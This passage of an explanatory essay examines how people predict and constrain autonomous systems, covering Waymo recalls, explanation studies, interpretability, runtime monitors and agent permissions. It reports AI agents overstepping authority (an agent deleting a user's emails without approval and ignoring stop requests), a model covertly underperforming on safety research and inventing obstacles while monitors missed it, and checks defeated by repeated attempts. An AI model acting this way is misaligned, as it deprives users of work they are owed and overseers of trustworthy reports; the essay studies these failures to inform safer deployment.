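The second November recall followed a collision. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes a car that followed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

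A driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing lorry assumes that the officer is still there and that the last signal still applies. The driver is acting on something out of sight, which Kirsh thought sensing alone could not make possible. Waymo's cars may well keep some record of what they have detected, but in this case either the record was inadequate or the software did not use it well enough.

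Hogan lists related questions, such as what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if a detour leads onto a freeway where the car is not allowed to drive. He wrote the list after the recall, when such questions are easy to think of. Even so, they are known unknowns, because anyone can write them down and stage the situations with an actor on a closed road. It is harder to foresee exactly when a lorry will hide an officer from a particular camera, but a tester can try hundreds of timings without knowing which will occur on the street.

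In an older recall for a similar mistake, Waymo reported that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The company had fully deployed corrective software by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began to examine whether the fix had worked on 6 November 2026, because most of the incidents reported to it came after the software was fully deployed. The query covers 2,895 vehicles.

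In both cases the car did the right thing at first, so it would have passed a test that ended when it stopped for the bus or the officer. Only a longer test could have revealed the fault. If the office robot has to wait for someone to cross the corridor, the tester should keep watching until the person has crossed, and sometimes have the person pause behind a pillar on the way.

### What the count of incidents leaves out

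Waymo thought it had dealt with these problems more than once:

| Problem | Waymo's response | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Cars set off too early near school buses | New software in all affected cars by 17 November 2025 | Most of the reported incidents |
| Cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions and better handling of closures, from April 2026 | Seven entries in the Bay Area on 18 May |
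| Cars entered construction zones | New software in all driverless cars by 29 June | Eight entries from 1 October to 6 November |
| Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Software change on 6 November | Three entries on 9 November |

The table mostly contains fixes that didn't work, because it is built from recalls and a fix that works leaves nothing to report. It therefore can't show how often Waymo's fixes fail. Some of the fixes in it may have prevented many entries without preventing all of them. The table does show that a software update alone is a poor reason to assume a problem is over. Each update gives the fleet a new policy, and the evidence for that policy has to come from what the cars do afterwards.

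The filings list 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones from April to November, 11 of them between 1 October and 9 November. If Waymo's cars made half a million trips a week in that later period, they had about one such entry per 260,000 trips. That rate is nearly useless to a road worker, because most of those trips never went near a closed freeway lane. She needs to know how often the cars entered a closed lane when they came to one. Eleven entries would be one in 100 if the cars came to 1,100 closed lanes in that time, and one in 10,000 if they came to 110,000.

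The entries were also clustered, with sixteen of the 24 on four days and seven of those on 18 May. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, whereas human drivers differ from one another. The rule of three assumes that failures are independent, so it can be badly misleading for a fleet. A thousand clean passes of one well-marked closure are weak evidence that the cars will handle an oddly marked one, which every arriving car may misread until someone moves the cones or stops the service.

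The last row of the table shows that the update of 6 November had not solved the problem. Bunching also makes it hard to tell whether the update made things worse. The pace rose from eight entries in 37 days to three in three days, but if the three cars met the same closure, they are closer to one failure than three. One failure in three days would be unremarkable at the earlier pace of about one every four or five days.

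### An agent that deleted its user's email

Software agents can surprise an operator in the same way after a much smaller change of setting. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on social media that an agent had started deleting the emails in her inbox. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a person's computer and accounts. Yue had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved.

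One user's AI agent had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. When she gave it access to her real inbox, it began deleting messages in bulk without asking. She messaged it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to halt it.

Yue traced the failure to the size of the real inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job fills that space, the agent program replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, a step called compaction. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction to wait for approval.

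Some made-up numbers show why weeks of good behaviour were such weak evidence. Suppose the model has room for 400 emails before compaction starts, and the test inbox contains 100, so compaction never happens during the test. A user could repeat the test 1,000 times without a failure and conclude, by the rule of three, that the agent fails in fewer than 0.3 percent of runs. This would be correct for the test inbox, but in an inbox of 5,000 emails, compaction is certain, and the agent may lose the instruction on the first attempt.

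A big inbox is easy to overlook as a distribution shift because the emails may have been no more unusual than the ones in the test. But the job was longer, and its length triggered a part of the program that the test had never used. A deployer can look for such thresholds by asking the designer what changes when a job gets longer, or by running at least one test at full size on a copy of the data.

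Yue had foreseen that the agent might delete the wrong messages, so she told it to wait. She had not expected it to lose that instruction. The instruction was part of the text that the program shortened, so it was least reliable during the longest jobs, when there was most to delete. Users of such agents already knew that summaries lose details, but had not foreseen which detail would be lost or when.

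### Agents that exceed their authority

Yue's account covers one agent and one inbox, and leaves out the many people whose agents tidied their mail without trouble. Experiments can also count the runs in which nothing goes wrong. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University reported that AI agents exceeded the authority they had been given in 19.2 percent of runs.

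If a deployer's own tasks had the same rate and each run were independent, the chance of at least one such action in ten runs would be about 88 percent. She should then plan for agents to overstep, even though she can't predict in which run it will happen or what the agent will do.

The 19.2 percent rate applies to the researchers' tasks. Another deployer's rate could be much higher or lower, because an agent has more opportunities to exceed its authority when it has narrow permissions and a difficult job than when it is allowed to do almost anything. The rate also counts a run in which an agent opens one extra folder the same as a run in which it empties an inbox. The UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 findings have a similar limit, since they also come from tests rather than a count of ordinary use.

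A rate measured on agents working alone may also be too low for a team, given how cheating spread between agents in Vaid's experiments.

### Work that got worse without notice

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes behavior that is harder for users to see than an agent deleting email. The company's GPT-6 Astra model was doing worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff who had been using it for research saw it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles.

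To measure the effect, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items under the capabilities framing and about 10 percent under the safety framing. A low score alone might only mean that the tasks were too hard for the model, but here the same model did better on similar work with a different stated purpose.

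A researcher who used the model for a few tasks could hardly have detected this from the results. A tester needs about 490 independent items under each framing to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 10 percent completion rate from a 16 percent one at the usual 5 percent significance level. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so a tester probably needs more. The staff could notice something sooner because they saw how the model worked as well as its final scores, and even one invented obstacle is suspicious.

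Researchers had discussed models that deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", for years, but OpenAI did not expect this model to do it in ordinary work, or its automated monitors to miss most of it. Such misses are a serious problem for an operator who relies on a monitor to catch what nobody predicted.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. Some safety research looks harmful out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring so that researchers can build better monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. It would also have been far easier to handle, because the researcher could have rephrased the request or done the work herself. If she instead gets a poor result that looks like an honest attempt, she may conclude that the idea doesn't work and abandon it.

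GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap between the two framings, so a developer who expected the new model to behave like the old one would have predicted no gap. OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It did not find the exact cause, so it has little basis for predicting whether Astra's successor will have the same gap, a larger one or none. OpenAI can run the matched tasks again, but this will detect the problem only in the kinds of work the tasks cover.

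## Do explanations help people predict what a system will do?

When a system does something unexpected, as GPT-6 Astra did, people often want an explanation because it may help them predict what the system will do next. Bellot and colleagues proved that a system's past behaviour alone can be consistent with several possible next actions. A true explanation of why the system acted as it did could rule some of them out.

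Researchers can measure whether an explanation helps people predict what a system will do. They show someone the system's answer to one question and ask what it will answer to a related question, both with and without the explanation. The explanation has high "simulatability" if people who have read it predict the system's next answers better. Suppose the helpline's model refuses a refund and explains that the warranty has expired. A reader would predict that the model will grant the refund to a customer whose warranty is still valid. If it refuses that customer too, the explanation has made the reader's prediction worse, even if it sounded sensible.

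### People reading a model's explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's answers, using 28 volunteers and OpenAI's GPT-4. The volunteers saw a yes/no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, along with the model's answer. They then predicted its answer to an altered question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They guessed once without the model's explanation and again after reading it. The study used 50 original questions, each altered in seven ways.

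| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Swapped a key word for a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
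| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

With explanations, the volunteers made about 14 more correct predictions in 700 overall, which could well be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the same question twice, because the explanation always came in the second round.

The volunteers' notes suggest that people did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, and badly when the question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them away from a correct guess.

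Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. The models could apparently decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. Their predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A developer who tests explanations only on other models may therefore overestimate how much the explanations help customers.

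### Feeling able to predict

The growth in confidence matters because a deployer usually decides how closely to watch a system by how predictable it feels. Schuff and colleagues, whose participants did not notice that randomness had made their predictions worse, designed a six-statement questionnaire to measure this feeling. It covers whether people feel they have seen enough of the system (the epistemic aspect), whether they see a consistent pattern in what it does (the aleatory aspect), and whether they feel able to say what it will do next (the effective aspect).

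In the first test of the questionnaire, people's scores on the three aspects rose and fell almost together, so a single average loses little information. Someone could still score high on one aspect and low on another. For example, a receptionist who has watched a robot turn at random for a year might feel that she has seen plenty of it and still see no pattern.

In the study of the sentiment program, some participants saw which words had contributed most to each decision, with the same information shown either as coloured highlighting or as a bar chart. People who saw the highlighting felt better able to predict the program than those who saw the bars, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy. With only 25 people assigned to each version, the study could have missed a modest effect. People who trusted the program more tended to predict it less accurately.

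The explanations were true, because the program only added up scores for individual words. So a faithful explanation is not always enough. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants mistook their own sense of whether a sentence was positive for knowledge of the program. In a separate study with coloured shapes and meaningless labels, where common sense was no help, people's ratings did follow how predictable the system was.

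### Explanations that help other models

Larger studies have models read the explanations, which makes thousands of trials practical. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested the explanations of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. In one task, a model reads a patient's profile, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for a patient whose profile differs in at most two features. Most of the cases came from real records, which avoids the odd combinations of features that a program might generate.

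Mayne and colleagues report the share of avoidable errors that the explanations removed:

G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, they remove 10 of the 30 points of error, so G is 33 percent. The explanations raised accuracy for every model, by between 4 and 11 percentage points, with G between 11 and 37 percent.

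Most of this benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, G fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which left roughly 90 percent of the benefit. The small remainder is evidence that a model's own explanations contain information about its behavior that outsiders can't easily infer. But an explanation may help a deployer mostly by stating clearly how any competent model would judge the case.

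Between 6 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted the opposite. The average gain is therefore of little use to a deployer who needs to predict one particular decision correctly.

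Developers can also train a model to give more useful explanations. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes rewarding a model when its written reasoning lets another model predict its answer to an altered question. According to a later summary in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the training improved these predictions by 35 percentage points when the questions contained a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only 2 points on a broader set of benchmark questions.

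### Forecasting without an explanation

Reasoning models write a long text before they answer. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) treat this text as data from which another network can learn to forecast, rather than as an account of how the model reached its answer. Their forecaster takes one run as input, including the question, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts either how likely the model is to give the same answer if asked again, or how much the answer depends on each passage in the question.

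To get training data, the researchers ran the model ten times on each question and ten more times with each passage removed. If the model gives an answer in all ten original runs but in only four without a certain passage, that passage gets a score of 0.6. They trained a copy of the model to predict these scores from a single run. For comparison, they had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 predict the scores from the same runs. The table shows how well each model ranked the cases, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

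| Forecast | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B: effect of removing a passage | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-3-7B: same answer again | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-2B: effect of removing a passage | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5-2B: same answer again | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The forecaster did better in every row and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but its lead varied by task. When OLMo was checking factual claims, Claude was slightly better at forecasting repeated answers (0.61 to 0.58). On logic puzzles, the forecaster scored 0.63 and Claude only 0.07.

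In a further test, the forecaster worked without the reasoning. Its score for repeated answers on OLMo fell from 0.57 to 0.32, so the reasoning contains evidence about whether the model will change its answer. The score for removed passages fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, so the forecaster could predict which passages mattered almost as well from the question and answer alone.

Such a forecaster could help a deployer decide which answers a person should check, although it wouldn't explain why an answer was unstable. It would need training on the deployer's own kind of question. When Levy and colleagues moved it to a new set of questions without further training, its scores for repeated answers were between 0.01 and 0.24. It also starts as a copy of the model it forecasts, and a company that rents a closed model can't make one. Both models in the study were small, so the results are weaker evidence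 about the largest ones.

### Reading a network's internals

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model by examining its activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three tools for reading activations help people predict behaviour that arises in ordinary use.

The researchers began by looking for odd behaviour in a large collection of prompts, most of them from real conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that produces random numbers. The code could return values up to 11, but Gemma gave the maximum as about 9 in 26 of 30 replies. An AI investigator then edited the prompt and found that the names of the code's two settings, "max" and "min", were causing the mistake. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

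The researchers used thousands of such experiments as a test with known answers. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. It worked either from the text alone or with one of three tools. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in ordinary language, and the third breaks them down into labelled features.

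None of the tools improved the forecasts. Across 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was the same for a second model, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the forecasts. Karvonen and colleagues had another model search overnight for better ways to use the tools, but it found none.

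The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned that one caused the other. The tool that writes descriptions produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. In the coding example, learning that the network had registered the word "max" and a range of numbers would be of little use, because anyone can see both in the conversation.

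The same kinds of tools did better in auditing experiments from 2025 and 2026, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective or keep a secret, then measured whether the tools helped an auditor discover it. Karvonen and colleagues think this was easier because the secret appeared in the model's activations but not in the conversation, which made it stand out. A tool that finds a planted secret may therefore not help predict how an ordinary model will respond to an unusual customer.

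This null result covers only tools that read activations without altering them, and methods that trace how a network's parts affect one another might do better. Every behaviour in the test also had a cause that someone could find by editing the prompt. A deployer can make such an edit and see what happens, and a full investigation cost only one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model. Interpretability would be most valuable where no such check exists, for example in finding out whether a model behaved well because it had silently recognised a test. The tools' failure on the easier cases is a reason to distrust them on these harder ones.

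Training on the results of the edits worked better. Two models trained this way to predict how edits would change their own behaviour improved substantially, reaching about the level of Opus 4.8 reading the text. But in a further comparison, a different model trained on the same results did just as well. This agrees with Mayne and colleagues' finding that an outsider can supply most of what a model's self-explanation offers.

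### Generalising from a few successes

Many deployers ask a model some questions, see which it gets right, and guess what else it can do, without using any of these methods. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 such guesses. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, then saw its answer to another question and could revise the estimate.

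For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. Few people think they can judge someone's arithmetic from their knowledge of a television comedy. When people did generalise, they often assumed that similar questions were equally easy. Llama 2, for example, correctly worked out what position Claire was playing after a series of swaps in a football team, but failed on a nearly identical question about Alice.

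Vafa and colleagues used the survey to train a program that imitates people's guesses, then compared its guesses with the results of eight models. When mistakes mattered little, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. When a user would rely on a model only if 99 percent sure that it was right, GPT-4 matched them worst, because it answered so much correctly that people became overconfident about the rest. The scores in the 99 percent case were close, from 0.379 to 0.392, and all eight models are now old. The study shows how a better model can be riskier to delegate to, but doesn't establish that this is true of today's models.

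Other studies help explain the overconfidence. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect a model to struggle with the mathematics problems that people find hard, even when its results are unrelated to human difficulty. Making the AI seem less human reduced overuse. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that experience on one task affects expectations about others, which suggests that users form a single impression of the system. A helpline manager who has read fifty fluent apologies from a model may therefore trust it with delivery dates, even though it could be inventing them. She could judge its reliability better by testing it on questions about delivery dates.

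### Predictable and legible motion

People who work beside a robot rarely have time to read an explanation, but its movements can show what it is about to do. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), the roboticists Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa described two ways a movement can help. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, while legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

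Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up one of two cups. Both are 40 centimetres ahead of its hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. If the observer knows that the robot wants the right-hand cup, the most predictable movement is a straight line to it. If she doesn't know, the start of that line is ambiguous, because the hand is also getting closer to the left-hand cup. A legible movement swings out to the right early on, so that she can tell sooner which cup the robot is reaching for.

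Dragan and colleagues model an observer who expects robots to move efficiently, so she favours the goal for which the path so far wastes the least effort. In this example, with effort measured by distance, her estimate that the hand is going to the right-hand cup is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(L − R)/s))

where L and R are the remaining distances to the left and right cups, and s sets how much inefficiency she tolerates. Let s be 5 centimetres. When the hand is halfway along the straight line, L is 25 and R is 20.6, so P is about 71 percent. If the hand has instead swung out to a point 12 centimetres to the right at the same depth, L is 29.7 and R is 20.1, and P rises to 87 percent. The detour adds only about 2 centimetres to the whole movement.

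An observer who already knows the goal may find the detour odd, and a very wide swing could confuse anyone. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far the robot may depart from the expected path. The best route depends on who is watching. The usual route is best for the night porter, who knows that the cleaning robot is going to the kitchen. A visitor walking towards it in the corridor needs it to move clearly to one side early enough for her to take the other.

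Legibility also depends on which goals the observer thinks the robot might have. If there is a plate beyond the right-hand cup, the same swing could suggest that the robot is reaching for the plate. The movement shows only what the robot is trying to do, so someone who correctly sees that it is reaching for the cup still can't tell whether it will knock the cup over.

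## Can operators keep a system safe without predicting its actions?

Even with good explanations and legible movements, people can't predict everything a machine will do. Safety engineers often accept this and limit the machine so that nothing it can still do should cause serious harm. They don't try to predict which of the remaining actions it will take. An office manager doesn't need to know which way the cleaning robot will turn if it always stops before it reaches anyone.

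### Limiting where the system runs

The simplest limit a deployer can set is on the setting, or operational design domain. For example, keeping a robot on a floor without stairs prevents it from falling down them, whatever its policy. Narrowing the domain removes many situations at once, including some that nobody has listed.

A deployer can also withdraw a system when conditions change. Waymo suspended its driverless service on 18 November because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). But *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars had already caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets. To withdraw the cars in time, somebody still has to predict the weather, though not what the cars will do.

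### A simple controller that can take over

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that tests before release can't guarantee that a learned system will behave only in ways its designers anticipated. Its remedy is the simplex architecture. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple controller does less, but engineers can check it thoroughly. A runtime monitor switches to the simple controller when the machine's state gets too close to a limit.

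Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly, but can't prove it for a fast one. They allow the fast program to rearrange the list but not to add, remove or change any item, then check that the result is in order, which is quick. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

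Checking a robot is harder because people may not be able to tell whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. The Boeing 777 works on this principle. Its normal flight software is complex, and its backup uses control rules from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

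Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a small rover. A neural network drove it along a corridor about 20 metres long, while a separate, protected part of the computer read a laser scanner and controlled the motors. As an obstacle got closer, the protected part limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the protected part triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

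The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. The monitor slowed it near the walls, and it finished the course without a collision. The limits worked without anyone having to predict the weaving. However, the researchers ran only a few demonstrations in one corridor, and they had set the zones by experiment because the wheels slid on its floor.

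### Stopping before the robot reaches a person

The same reasoning gives the cleaning robot a stopping distance. Suppose it moves at 1.5 metres per second, its monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to react, and it then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. It needs

1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres

to stop. If the monitor brakes whenever something is that close ahead, the robot will not drive into a waste bin, whatever the learned policy wants. The guarantee requires that the sensors detect the bin, the brakes work as measured, and the robot can't exceed 1.5 metres per second.

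A person may be walking towards the robot, so the distance has to be longer. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give the calculation for factory robots that work near people:

S = vt + v²/(2a) + h(t + v/a) + C

Here v is the robot's speed, t its reaction time and a its braking. The person's walking speed, h, is 1.6 metres per second, a figure from an international standard. C allows for measurement error and for how far part of a body can reach in before the sensor detects it. Engineers call this method speed and separation monitoring. With the cleaning robot's numbers, and leaving out C, the distances in metres are:

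| Robot's speed (m/s) | Robot's stopping distance | Distance the person walks meanwhile | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 1.12 | 1.46 |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.92 | 2.97 |

At full speed, the robot must start braking when the person is almost three metres away. The formula ensures only that the robot has stopped by the time they meet, so the person can still walk into it.

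Without having to predict the policy's actions, the designer still has to predict how well the robot brakes, how much grip the floor gives and how fast people move. These are easier to measure, though the measurements can be wrong for a particular office. If a freshly mopped floor halves the robot's deceleration, its stopping distance rises from 1.05 to 1.8 metres. Someone running for a lift will also cover more ground than the formula allows.

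### Permissions for software agents

A deployer can decide which files, accounts and commands a software agent may use. The firmest limit is to withhold an ability. If an agent can read and label emails but has no permission to delete them, it can't empty an inbox, even if it loses the instruction to ask before deleting.

By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally had permission only to read files and asked before changing them or running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes an alternative, sandboxing, in which the agent works freely inside set boundaries. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

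Asking a person to confirm each action is a weaker protection than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the company tested whether people catch dangerous ones by replacing one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6 percent of these commands. They blocked about 17 percent of those that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. A classifier that automatically checks each action blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

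The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is very large, and the testers added little to the automatic check. They caught only 6 commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. It may work better to ask users for approval less often and about bigger decisions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, though some of these rejections may be unrelated to safety.

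An automatic check that is sometimes wrong lowers the rate of harm but does not set a bound, and repeated attempts weaken it. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a check that wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe proposals. If a system keeps making unsafe proposals until one passes, and the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is

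1 − 0.95ᵏ

after k attempts. This is 40 percent after ten attempts and 92 percent after fifty. The system needn't be trying to get round the check, because many agents simply try something else when the check rejects an action. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, which limits the number of attempts but hands the decision back to the person who approves nearly everything.

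Wan and colleagues prove that a safety guarantee can hold for any policy if the check first fixes the whole set of permitted actions and limits the chance that the set contains any unsafe action. A speed limit works this way because the robot can't get a higher limit by repeating its request.

### Releasing in stages

A deployer can also limit how many people a fault affects by giving a new version to a few users first and keeping the old one ready. Anthropic released Claude Code's automatic check this way. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview for one group of business customers in March and a general release in July. In August it became the default for individuals and small teams, while large companies still had to turn it on themselves.

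Suppose a deployer has 20 cleaning robots, and a new control policy makes each updated robot spill its tank on one evening in ten. If staff take five evenings to trace the wet carpets to the update, updating all 20 robots at once would cause an average of ten spills, while updating only one at first would cause an average of half a spill. Starting with one robot prevents far fewer spills if staff notice a spill at once.

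Rollback, or returning to the old version, is quick if a trusted controller is already running beside the new one. Nesti and colleagues note that engineers first proposed the simplex architecture for testing new controllers and updating safety-critical systems while they run. But rollback restores only the software. It does not undo physical damage such as wet carpets, and deleted emails can be recovered only if somebody kept a copy.

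### What the sensors can't tell apart

All these limits on a robot's movements depend on its sensors. In Nesti and colleagues' rover, the neural network and the safety monitor used distances from the same laser scanner. A laser beam can pass through a clean glass door, so both might miss the door. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to perception, so that the safety part can also help check what the learned part has detected.

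Better software can't fully compensate for missing information. Suppose the cleaning robot's downward-facing sensor gives the same reading for a black rug and a stairwell. The monitor must either let the robot onto both or keep it off both. Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

R ≥ U − δ

U is the chance that the monitor lets the robot proceed when moving is safe, and R is the chance that it allows an unsafe move. δ measures how different the sensor readings are in the two situations, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable. If δ is 0, a monitor that lets the robot clean the rug 95 percent of the time will also let it drive into the stairwell at least 95 percent of the time. Adding a second sensor that raises δ to 0.9 could lower that risk to 5 percent, but no further.

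### Harms without a measurable limit

A simple program can compare a distance, a speed or a sum of money with a limit. The company that uses a language model on its helpline can therefore cap each refund at £50, even if it can't predict which customers will get one. No similar measurement separates a misleading answer from a helpful one. The company could have another model grade the answers, but the grader would make mistakes too, so the company would again have a rate of bad answers rather than a guaranteed limit.

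Similarly, the cleaning robot can push a stack of contracts into a bin without exceeding its speed limit. Permissions would not have prevented GPT-6 Astra from doing poor work on safety research either, because it was using tools it was allowed to use.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

A simple controller often makes a machine safe by stopping it, but stopping can cause harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but they sent so many of these requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

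A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute but 30 arrive. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait half an hour.

Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 "stoppages". That is probably the better description, because Fortune puts Waymo's fleet in the city at hundreds of cars. People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

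Each stop may have looked cautious, since a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. The harm came from many cars stopping in the wrong places at the same time, for the same reason. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. A staged release can miss a fault like this, because it appears only when the fleet is large and many cars need help at the same time.

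Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks. A car that relies on remote staff can't reach them without a connection. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park. It then gave the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, relying less on confirmation.

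A safe fallback has to suit the situation. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the Boeing 777's backup controller keeps the plane flying. A car needs to be able to leave traffic, and a cleaning robot should not stop in front of a fire exit.

### Handing control to a person

Waymo's remote staff were there for cases the cars could not resolve alone. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such a role is difficult. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. The operators then get little practice, but have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

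Operators also need time to understand the situation. Bainbridge mentions that people who ran industrial plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a machine has no such preparation. Even motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

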